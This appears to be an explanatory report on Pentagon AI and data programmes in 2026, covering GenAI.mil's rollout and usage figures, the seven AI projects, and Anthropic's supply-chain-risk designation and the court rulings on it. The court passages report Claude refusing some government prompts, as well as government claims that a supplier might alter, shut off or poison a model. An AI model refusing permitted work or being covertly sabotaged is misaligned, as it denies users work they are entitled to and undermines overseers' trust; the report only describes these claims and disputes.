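The services have issued their own plans. The acting Navy secretary signed a data and AI strategy, announced in July after more than a year of work, according to the Department of the Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026). The Department of the Air Force's *DAF Data Strategy* set out a decentralised approach and listed the Pentagon's 2026 data strategy as "pending". The Army opened a data operations centre in April as a six-month pilot and later extended it by a year, according to Harper's *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year* (2026).

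The Marine Corps has issued the most detailed instructions. On December 2 it assigned senior officers to 26 areas of data, such as aviation and intelligence, according to *Marine Corps issues edict on data domains and stewardship* (Harper, 2026). These officers must appoint "data stewards", who will make approved datasets available and measure their quality and how quickly they arrive. All official Marine Corps systems must connect to the War Data Platform and a Navy platform called Jupiter, and a direct link to any other platform needs a waiver.

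This is progress, because a team that wants aviation data now knows whom to ask. But it came more than five years after Hicks told components to appoint data leaders, and ten months after the deadline for the catalogues. The Pentagon has not published how many components met that deadline, how many requests owners have refused or how often Michael has overruled them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the seven-day rule has released any datasets.

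### The classification pilot

On October 5, Feinberg also ordered a pilot that uses AI to help classify information. He argued that wrong classifications were "trapping vital data in stovepipes", according to DefenseScoop. The pilot uses the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME) and was to start on a small scale within six months. By November 24 the Pentagon was introducing the system, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). Until now, specially authorised officials have made original classification decisions. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the Pentagon's single reference for those decisions.

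Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that Feinberg was right about over-classification and that most information is not very sensitive. He also warned that AI could misclassify material faster than people do, and that adversaries could piece together secrets from declassified fragments. The pilot should therefore count labels that are too strict separately from labels that are too loose, because the Pentagon can later correct a strict label that delays a project, but it cannot take back a secret once an adversary has read it.

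## Running the seven AI projects and reporting on them

The Pentagon wanted the services' data chiefly for its pace-setting projects. Hegseth's AI strategy, published by the Department of War, presents these projects as a new standard for running AI work. Each has an accountable programme leader, who works with a sponsoring organisation such as a military command. The deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, and Emil Michael receive monthly progress reports. The intended users of each project had to demonstrate a first version by July 9, 2026, six months after the memorandum. The strategy sets no separate deadline for any of the seven.

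### The seven projects

The purposes below come from the strategy and from CDAO's front page as it stood in September 2026.

- **Swarm Forge** brings elite military units together with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Federal News Network reported in May that the AI office had recently asked companies for proposals. CDAO reports that it launched the project with US Special Operations Command and took new drone capabilities from development to trained operators in 90 days.
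- **Agent Network** develops AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, for managing battles. Their work would extend from planning a campaign to the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it. CDAO launched the project with US Indo-Pacific Command and plans to deploy the first targeting agents within a year.
- **Ender's Foundry** uses AI to speed up simulation, so that developers and troops can try out systems and tactics against an enemy that also has AI.
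- **Open Arsenal** is meant to turn technical intelligence into new weapons "in hours, not years".
- **Project Grant** is meant to change deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results".
- **GenAI.mil** gives the Pentagon's three million staff access to commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 and had models from three companies by the end of August 2026.
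- **Enterprise Agents** is to produce a "playbook" for building agents that do administrative work.

CDAO's list of 2026 milestones, which predates the office's November name change, covers only Swarm Forge, Agent Network and GenAI.mil. The other four projects may still have produced results. Open Arsenal and Project Grant are intelligence projects, and the Pentagon is unlikely to announce classified results on a public website. The public also can't tell whether all seven projects met the July deadline, because the monthly reports go to Feinberg and Michael, not the public.

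The delivery claims for the two warfighting projects warrant caution. Getting a drone to trained operators in 90 days is very fast for the Pentagon, if the 90 days began when development did. But the claim doesn't cover how many drones the operators received or whether the drones still work when an enemy jams their signals. CDAO credits Agent Network with "tangible results", yet the only results it describes are an agent framework and targeting agents that it expected to deploy later.

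Project Grant is the hardest of the seven to judge because its aim is not stated plainly enough for anyone outside the project to tell whether it has succeeded. Its description probably means that the military would put changing kinds of pressure on an adversary and use AI to interpret the response. Andrew Mapes used nearly the same words when he described it to Federal News Network, so his interview does not clarify the aim.

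The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define "alignment", which could mean that an AI system does what its users intend or that the Pentagon's offices agree with one another. Under the first meaning, accepting imperfect alignment for the sake of speed is easy to defend for an agent that fills out travel forms, because someone can correct the form, but much harder to defend for one that proposes targets.

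### The launch of GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil has the fullest public record of the seven projects. The Pentagon opened it on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini for Government. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) called Gemini the first of several frontier models the platform would offer. Staff could use the platform for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.

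Many employees learned of the platform from a pop-up on their computers. In its own account of the day, the Department of War acknowledged that staff were at first concerned about whether the tool was legitimate, but said these concerns disappeared once posters went up around the building and Hegseth emailed everyone to say the tool was live.

Other accounts were less positive. Fortune (2026) noted that DefenseScoop had found the rollout hasty in December, with some service members and workers unaware of the initiative when it began. DefenseScoop (2026) later reported mixed early reactions from users, but also that the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and Space Force had all since made GenAI.mil their preferred system. A service's headquarters makes that choice, so it is better evidence of official support than of users' opinions.

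### Kliger's part in the launch

GovCIO Media & Research reported that Kliger "helped launch" GenAI.mil as a member of the Pentagon's DOGE team, while MeriTalk credited him with overseeing the launch. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with the online encyclopedia entry that dates his arrival on the team to December 2025. If the entry is right, he had been there for at most eight days when the platform opened.

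In eight days, Kliger could have helped with the launch, but he could not have planned a system for three million people or got Gemini through a security review, so "helped launch" is the safer description. The work of getting people to use the platform continued for months afterwards. He may have worked on the platform earlier from another agency, or the entry may be wrong about the month, as it seems to be about when he left the tax agency. No official start date has surfaced. If he did arrive in December, he deserves little of the blame for a hasty rollout.

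It is not publicly known what Kliger did on the Drone Dominance Program, the effort to supply attack drones. That program is separate from Swarm Forge, one of the seven projects, which tests ways of fighting. There is no evidence that Kliger's drone work contributed to Swarm Forge's 90-day delivery, although he was chief data officer for part of the year in which it happened.

### How many people use GenAI.mil

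The Pentagon has regularly released user figures for GenAI.mil, but they do not all count the same thing. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* announced in February 2026 that the platform had passed one million unique users in two months. In June, DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reported Michael's figure of 1.5 million users. Three days later, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) gave the same number as "daily" users. By the start of July, the total was close to 1.7 million, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026).

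Two figures from the same week in September seem to contradict each other. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, told a conference that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million used it "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). But a top Pentagon official gave a weekly figure of more than 2 million users, which is higher than Mazol's total (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

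| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it is said to count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2 | 1.1 million | Unique users to date | DefenseScoop |
| April 23 | Over 1.2 million | "Discrete users" | DefenseScoop |
| June 12 | 1.5 million | Personnel using the platform | DefenseScoop |
| June 15 | 1.5 million | Daily users | Constantin |
| About June 26 | Over 1.6 million | Personnel who have used it | Department of War |
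| July 2 | Almost 1.7 million | Users | Kelley |
| September 22 | 1.7 million | Personnel who have used it | Harper |
| September 22 | About 500,000 | People who use it nearly every day | Harper |
| September 24 | Over 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

"Daily" in the June report was almost certainly a mistake. If 1.5 million people had used GenAI.mil every day in June, two-thirds of them would have had to stop doing so by September. The September figures may conflict because Mazol's total was out of date. It was nearly the same as the one from early July, and the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August could have brought in several hundred thousand new people. The weekly figure could also count visits or accounts instead of individuals.

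The comparison with 80,000 is misleading too. Constantin presented that figure as the platform's starting point in December. According to Mazol, roughly 80,000 people in the department used any generative AI when the second Trump administration took office, on models that the Air Force's research laboratory and others had built themselves. The increase is still large, but it took about a year and a half and includes people who moved from the older tools.

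GenAI.mil's user base grew unevenly. It had 1.1 million users at the beginning of February, and GovCIO Media & Research quoted a Pentagon official who still put the number at about 1.1 million some weeks later. It gained another 300,000 between late April and mid-June. Kliger was chief data officer for at least some of that period, but nothing connects him with the rise, and a platform that every service has adopted would probably have grown without him.

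### Why users and prompts do not measure military value

A "unique user" may be someone who opened GenAI.mil only once, after the defense secretary sent an email telling staff to use it. Mazol's figure of half a million near-daily users is better evidence that people find the platform useful, since few would return that often to a tool that didn't help them. Those users make up about 30 per cent of the people who had tried it and a sixth of the whole workforce.

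Prompt counts have the same weakness, because a prompt can be a serious question about a supply route, a joke, or another attempt at a question the model had failed to answer. CDAO reported nearly 40 million prompts when the platform reached a million users, or about 40 per user.

Suppose a contracting office writes 100 purchase descriptions a month, each taking six hours. With GenAI.mil, drafting takes one hour and checking takes four, so the office saves 100 hours a month. If one document in ten has an error that checkers miss and that later takes eight hours to repair, the saving falls to 20 hours. At 30 prompts per draft, the office adds 3,000 prompts a month to the Pentagon's total in either case. A worse model that needed 60 prompts per draft would look twice as successful by that measure.

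Even the 20 hours do little for the military unless the office uses them, for example to get spare parts under contract sooner.

The Pentagon has made one claim about results. In June it reported that people were using GenAI.mil to cut "many tasks from months to days". This could well be true of work such as searching thousands of pages of regulations. To check it, an outsider would need to know which tasks these were, how long they took before and after, and whether the quality declined.

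Hegseth's strategy requires the AI office to measure both how much people use AI systems and their "mission impact", and makes these measures the main basis for deciding which projects get money. It also requires measures of how quickly the projects deploy AI. Hegseth wanted these speed measures within 30 days, according to Air University, but the memorandum gives no date for the measures of impact. Speed and use are easier to count than impact, so there is a danger that officials will base funding on them by default and that project leaders will work to raise them.

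Scarce computing power increases the danger. At the conference that covered Mazol's figures, Cameron Stanley said it "scares me" that companies were putting AI into everything, mainly because neither the Pentagon nor industry had the capacity to run it all. He wanted models of the right size for each job, to reduce running costs. If a project's budget depends on heavy use, the people running it have little reason to choose a smaller model or to tell others that a task does not need AI.

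Each project needs its own measure of success. The Pentagon may already collect some of the evidence in the right-hand column below, but its public statements have not regularly included it.

| Project | Easy to count | Better evidence of value |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Drones delivered | Trial missions that succeed while an opponent jams the signals |
| Agent Network | Agents deployed | Time needed to make a plan, and the errors officers find in it |
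| Ender's Foundry | Simulations run | How well simulations predict the results of live exercises |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence reports processed | Time from a discovery about a foreign weapon to a tested response in the field |
| Project Grant | Analyses written | How often forecasts of an adversary's reaction prove correct |
| GenAI.mil | Users and prompts | Staff time saved after checking and repairs |
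| Enterprise Agents | Agents built | Tasks that agents finish without a person having to redo them |

Most of these need a comparison, either with the same unit before it had the tool or with a similar unit that still works without it. Someone outside the project should measure the results. The agents built on GenAI.mil show why. Harper reports that staff had created 100,000 of them by April, and two months later the Department of War put the number at hundreds of thousands. Many could be experiments that their makers tried once and forgot. A few dozen agents that reliably process travel claims or find errors in stock records would be worth more than those.

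### ChatGPT and Grok join Gemini

GenAI.mil offered only Google's models for almost nine months. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Both had cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest authorisation for systems that hold sensitive unclassified data, according to Vincent. The officials who launched the platform had also promised Anthropic's Claude, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic kept Claude off the platform.

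ChatGPT Mil lets staff chat with the model, upload files and set up customised assistants. The Pentagon expects them to use it for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that it could help with repetitive jobs such as filling out travel forms. These uses are modest compared with the strategy's language about military dominance, but they could save a workforce of three million a good deal of time.

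With a choice of models, staff can put the same question to two of them and look more closely where the answers differ. The Pentagon is also less vulnerable if one supplier raises its prices or withdraws. An unnamed official told Vincent that the department wanted to avoid "AI vendor lock".

The additions were slow by the strategy's own standard. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon announced its partnership with OpenAI on February 9, but staff did not get ChatGPT until August 31, more than 200 days later. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that months of security testing came first. The 30-day rule concerns new models, so a delay in adding a new supplier does not strictly break it. But the delay suggests that security approval is the slow step, and the Pentagon should be cautious about cutting it.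 A fair test from now on would compare the release date of each new Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok model with the date it appears on GenAI.mil.

The platform also had not fully met the strategy's goal of providing models "at all classification levels". In late September, Mazol was still describing the spread of frontier models to the Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks as a future step. So for most of GenAI.mil's first year, its public successes were in unclassified office work.

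### A new name and fewer names

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Vincent reported that it covers agencies' letters, websites, reports and job titles. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13 and moved its website from AI.mil to SI.mil.

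The new term does not refer to a new technology. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that exceed human abilities, and the models on GenAI.mil did not change when the office was renamed. Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. A duty to report to Congress on "artificial intelligence" therefore still applies to the renamed office. In early December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still wrote "AI", although Trump had called people who did not use his term "the enemy". Anyone looking for documents on the Pentagon's projects now has to search for both terms.

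The website redesign matters more than the change of name. Vincent found that by November 24 the leadership page listed only Stanley and Mapes, down from nine officials in September. The redesign also removed basic information about the office's priorities. The November announcement, as Newsroom America published it, mentions the War Data Platform and the Maven command software but none of the seven projects.

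Savan Kong, the Pentagon's former chief experience officer, told Vincent that new teams are entitled to reorganise, "but who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". He and others argued that companies, Congress and troops who depend on the office's tools need to know who is accountable for those tools. An unnamed former military official warned that secrecy could lead to the misuse of AI and to security problems at home and abroad.

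Agent Network, one of the seven projects, is supposed to put AI agents into Maven, which is a separate programme. An unnamed source said that the Army colonel listed as Maven's director in September no longer held the job. Pentagon spokespersons did not confirm this or name another director. The closest thing to a public reply is Stanley's announcement, which promised that existing programmes would continue "uninterrupted" and said the office had "moved beyond experimental prototypes".

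The office was still changing the site in late November, so the missing biographies could return. The department may also have left them out to protect staff from foreign spies, though that explanation is less convincing for officials whose names and photographs were online two months earlier. Withholding names is also hard to reconcile with the strategy, which promised "single accountable leaders" for the projects. Even the longer list in September gave nobody the title of leader of any of the seven. However, the trade publication GovCIO Media & Research had identified Capt. Ryan Hetrick as the lead of a GenAI.mil task force.

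### What outsiders can still use

Congress has the strongest means of finding out what the projects have delivered. Its committees can ask for the monthly reports and the results of the July demonstrations, in a closed session if necessary, and can withhold money until they get them. The Congressional Research Service writes public briefings that help members know what to ask. *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), for example, explains the order that put the AI office under Michael.

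*The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a guide for Pentagon programme managers by Courtney, a US Navy officer, points out that managers have to meet binding provisions in the 2026 defence authorisation act as well as Hegseth's demands for speed. Michael's barrier removal team cannot waive those provisions because Congress wrote them into law.

Members of Congress should be careful with the written answers they receive. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials' enthusiasm for using GenAI.mil to produce reports to Congress. Using a model can save staff many hours on a routine report, and is not improper if a knowledgeable person checks the result. But language models sometimes make convincing errors, and the report may be the only account of a programme that a committee sees. A committee could ask which official verified the figures and request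 the data behind them.

Unlike readers of their reports, auditors at GAO and the Pentagon inspector general's office can examine internal records, interview users and compare a project's claims with what its sponsoring command received. The inspector general's audit of Advana's data connections shows that auditors can look beyond an office's own description of its performance. Such audits take time, though, and the Pentagon had already ordered Advana's break-up when that one appeared.

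For everyone else, the best evidence is spread across several sources. Requests for proposals show what a project still needs to buy, and contract notices show who got the work and for how much. Officials tend to give new figures at conferences, as Mazol did, and reporters there can ask what the figures mean. Archived copies of AI.mil preserve the leadership list and the project descriptions. The Pentagon's online reading room for released records has an organisation chart of the AI office from February 2025, which is out of date but shows that the Pentagon can release such a chart.

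A narrow Freedom of Information Act request has the best chance of succeeding. A requester could ask for the July 2026 demonstration results of Enterprise Agents, an administrative project with less reason for secrecy than Agent Network or Open Arsenal. The results should show who tested the agents, on what tasks, and how often a person had to step in.

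## Working with the AI companies: contract terms and the Anthropic dispute

AI companies build the frontier models on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon has to agree with them on what its staff may use the models for. Kliger's announced duties included working directly with these companies. When he took the post on March 6, 2026, the Pentagon had just excluded one of them, Anthropic, from its supply chain after the company refused to drop two limits on the military's use of its model, Claude.

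### What the Pentagon needs from an AI company

AI companies usually sell their models under a usage policy, in which the customer promises not to use the model for certain purposes. The Pentagon negotiates its own version. In January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had fewer restrictions than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not see what Pentagon staff typed into the model.

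Access to classified work takes longer to arrange because the company needs a security clearance and officials have to approve its software for the kind of data it will handle. Anthropic received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 the government approved Claude for sensitive unclassified data. A month later the Chief Digital and AI Office gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, through other contractors' platforms, so Anthropic often didn't supply the model directly to the people using it.

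The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version of Claude before it goes into use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic responds to requests but does not run or supervise the tests. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, it does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it off. Updating it requires another round of testing and then replacing the whole model.

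Justice Department lawyers told a court in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*). Their concern is reasonable, because testers find faults only in the situations they think to try. But it applies equally to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and the government conceded in the same case that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

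The Pentagon also wants to be able to replace a supplier. Its chief information officer gave components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests that a model can become hard to separate from other systems. The best protection is to design each system so that another model can take over, and to keep the test results that the replacement would have to match. Having several suppliers also helps, but excluding Anthropic, one of the few frontier AI labs, leaves the Pentagon with fewer to choose from.

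### "Any lawful use" and Anthropic's two exceptions

In a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth's AI strategy requires an "any lawful use" clause in "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". Such a clause lets the Pentagon use the model for anything the law allows, with no added limits from the supplier.

Anthropic and the Pentagon had begun discussing the terms of Claude's use in autumn 2025, when they were planning to put it on GenAI.mil. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes lethal autonomous warfare as the use of a system that could, by itself, identify a military target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met, and fire.

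The best argument for the Pentagon's clause is that commanders need to know before an operation whether their tools will work. Words such as "mass" and "autonomous" have no settled meaning, and a dispute over them could arise during one. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, calls this "operational uncertainty". He argues that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but that the Pentagon must be able to make demands of a supplier its missions depend on.

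Two episodes support this argument, though neither is clear. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No military could plan around such a call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor as Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the sanctions that the company did not object to that use.

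The main weakness of "any lawful use" is that the Pentagon's own lawyers would often decide first what is lawful, sometimes in secret, and much surveillance law is older than these models. Anthropic argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". If an agency lawfully held the travel bookings, public posts and purchase records of ten million people, a team of analysts could study a few hundred of them closely, but a model could profile all of them. The clause would permit this as long as each step was legal.

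Anthropic's best argument is that it knows its models as their manufacturer. Amodei wrote to Michael that the company's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and he did not consider Claude reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. An engine maker can likewise refuse to certify an engine above a certain altitude, even where flying higher is legal. The Pentagon had also known about the limits from the start and worked under them for about two years.

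But a manufacturer's doubts about reliability justify a warning more easily than a lasting veto, because models improve and the Pentagon could test a later version of Claude and decide to accept the risk. The reliability argument is also weaker for surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but it also worried about what the technology would make possible when it worked. That second concern is a political judgement that Amodei was not elected to make.

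A more detailed contract might have satisfied both sides. It could have defined the two banned uses and listed the exceptions in advance, so nobody would have had to call the company during a mission. Michael seems to have thought a deal was possible as late as March 4, when he wrote to Amodei about the latest draft, "I think we are very close here."

### From the refusal to the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and none had raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods needed for national defence, to compel it to provide Claude without limits. The second threat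 implied that the Pentagon could not do without a product it was also threatening to label a risk.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Huamani.

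The formal justification came afterwards. Michael, whose investment in a competitor of Anthropic drew criticism, set out the alleged risk in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, and Anthropic received the letter on March 4. Reuters dated the designation to March 5, the day the chief information officer ordered components to remove Anthropic's products, according to the California court. The Pentagon named Kliger on March 6, and Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

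Anthropic estimated that the full set of sanctions would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about the consequences of working with it.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to bring two cases because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Both let him exclude a supplier if doing so is necessary for national security and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but they define the risk differently.

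| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Required notice | To committees of Congress | To the supplier, with a chance to respond; officials may delay it in urgent cases |
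| Court | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Designation lawful, by two votes to one, September 25, 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the sanctions on March 26, and in August she called them "illegal and baseless". Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against speech protected by the First Amendment. Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had publicly accused the company of "arrogance". The government replied that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused the clause without saying so publicly. Lin rejected this, partly because the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years without recording any supply-chain concern.

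She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, and that it should have received notice and a chance to object before the sanctions. Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company, and the record did not show which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered.

The government narrowed its technical case against Anthropic during the lawsuit. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates, and by the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin took this change as a sign that the original reasons were a pretext.

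Lin sided with the government on some points. She rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action, and accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose another AI supplier.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation a month later. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California record contains one example from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

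The majority held that the 2018 law does not require a supplier to have a bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," Katsas wrote, according to Bot Mutiny. The majority gave little weight to Anthropic's inability to access an installed model, because the Pentagon would need new versions and Anthropic would train them. It considered any error over the lack of advance notice to be harmless, because Anthropic had received the supporting documents on March 19 and responded, and Hegseth had refused in June to reconsider.

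Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Reading "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and the other verbs in the definition, she concluded that the word covers deliberate subversion by deceptive means, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. Her warning is hard to dismiss, because any company that trains its model to refuse some requests shapes what the model will do. The majority would answer that a mission can fail just as badly when the supplier means well.

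The two rulings on the statutes are compatible, and the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. On free speech, the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Michael's memorandum partly supports both accounts, because he listed the contract terms and the company's public statements as successive reasons for the growing risk. The courts also reviewed different measures. Lin's case included Trump's order to all agencies and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, which are harder to explain as caution about software than the exclusion the D.C. Circuit reviewed.

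Technology companies fear the decision's effect on other suppliers. The trade association CCIA called the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and said it increased uncertainty for contractors. CCIA had supported Anthropic in the case, as had former service secretaries, retired senior officers and some OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own statements showed concern about other threats.

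### The position in December 2026

Lin's ruling left the second designation in force, so Anthropic did not return to good standing with the Pentagon. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported that Michael wrote in early September that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". The appeals court had refused in April to suspend that designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

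On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. No decision on the request is publicly known as of early December, so the designation under the 2018 law is most likely still in force.

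The government has also appealed against Lin's provisional March order. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court had ruled. It is unclear whether the government has appealed against her August decision.

Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April, White House officials discussed collaboration with Amodei on Mythos, a new model Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity. News reports said the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. Lin considered this inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The government could answer that finding weaknesses in software is a different task from supporting troops in combat, but it gave her no evidence to explain the difference.

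### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

The lawsuit revealed Anthropic's negotiations in detail but only briefly covered its competitors' terms. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". In an internal memo of February 27, which The Information published, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" and accused both of lying about it. He was writing about his main rival hours after the Pentagon had said it would cut ties with his company, so his account needs checking against the contract.

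A company could accept "any lawful use" in its contract and still train its model to refuse certain requests. The Pentagon would then have a legal right to uses that the model would not perform. If OpenAI's safety layer works this way, ChatGPT has the same kind of built-in restriction that the appeals court counted against Claude. In that case, the main difference between the two companies is that OpenAI agreed to terms the Pentagon wanted.

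Google's and xAI's terms are best judged from the Pentagon's general position. The AI strategy requires the clause in every AI contract, and Vincent reported that the Pentagon has demanded unrestricted access to the generative AI products it buys for any purpose its leaders consider lawful. Both companies have models on GenAI.mil, so they have probably accepted some version of the clause. This is less certain for Google, because it was already supplying Gemini when Hegseth issued the strategy. The arrangements for GenAI.mil may also differ from those for classified work, where questions about targeting are more likely to come up.

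The contracts would settle most of this by showing how the permitted-use clause is worded, who decides whether a disputed use is lawful, and whether the company can withdraw the model or change its safeguards without the Pentagon's consent.

### Kliger's dealings with the labs

The only evidence linking Kliger to the Anthropic dispute is timing. Reuters, DefenseScoop and Breaking Defense included the dispute as background in their reports of his appointment, but none reported that he had taken part in it. The Next Web later connected his time at the Pentagon with the legal fight, but that does not establish what he did.

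The main decisions came before Kliger's appointment. By March 6, Anthropic had refused the clause, Trump and Hegseth had announced the sanctions, and Hegseth had signed the designation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Michael exchanged the drafts with Amodei, and Hegseth set the deadline. The talks began over GenAI.mil, a platform Kliger had helped launch, but this does not show that he had any part in them.

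The known steps in the Pentagon's agreements with other labs also happened outside Kliger's time as chief data officer. Both February agreements with OpenAI came before his appointment, and ChatGPT and Grok reached users only after the press had begun calling him a former official. Some of the preparation for those rollouts probably took place while he was in office, and his job description would have covered it. His emails and meeting records from that time would show whether he negotiated terms with any of the companies or only helped them obtain data.
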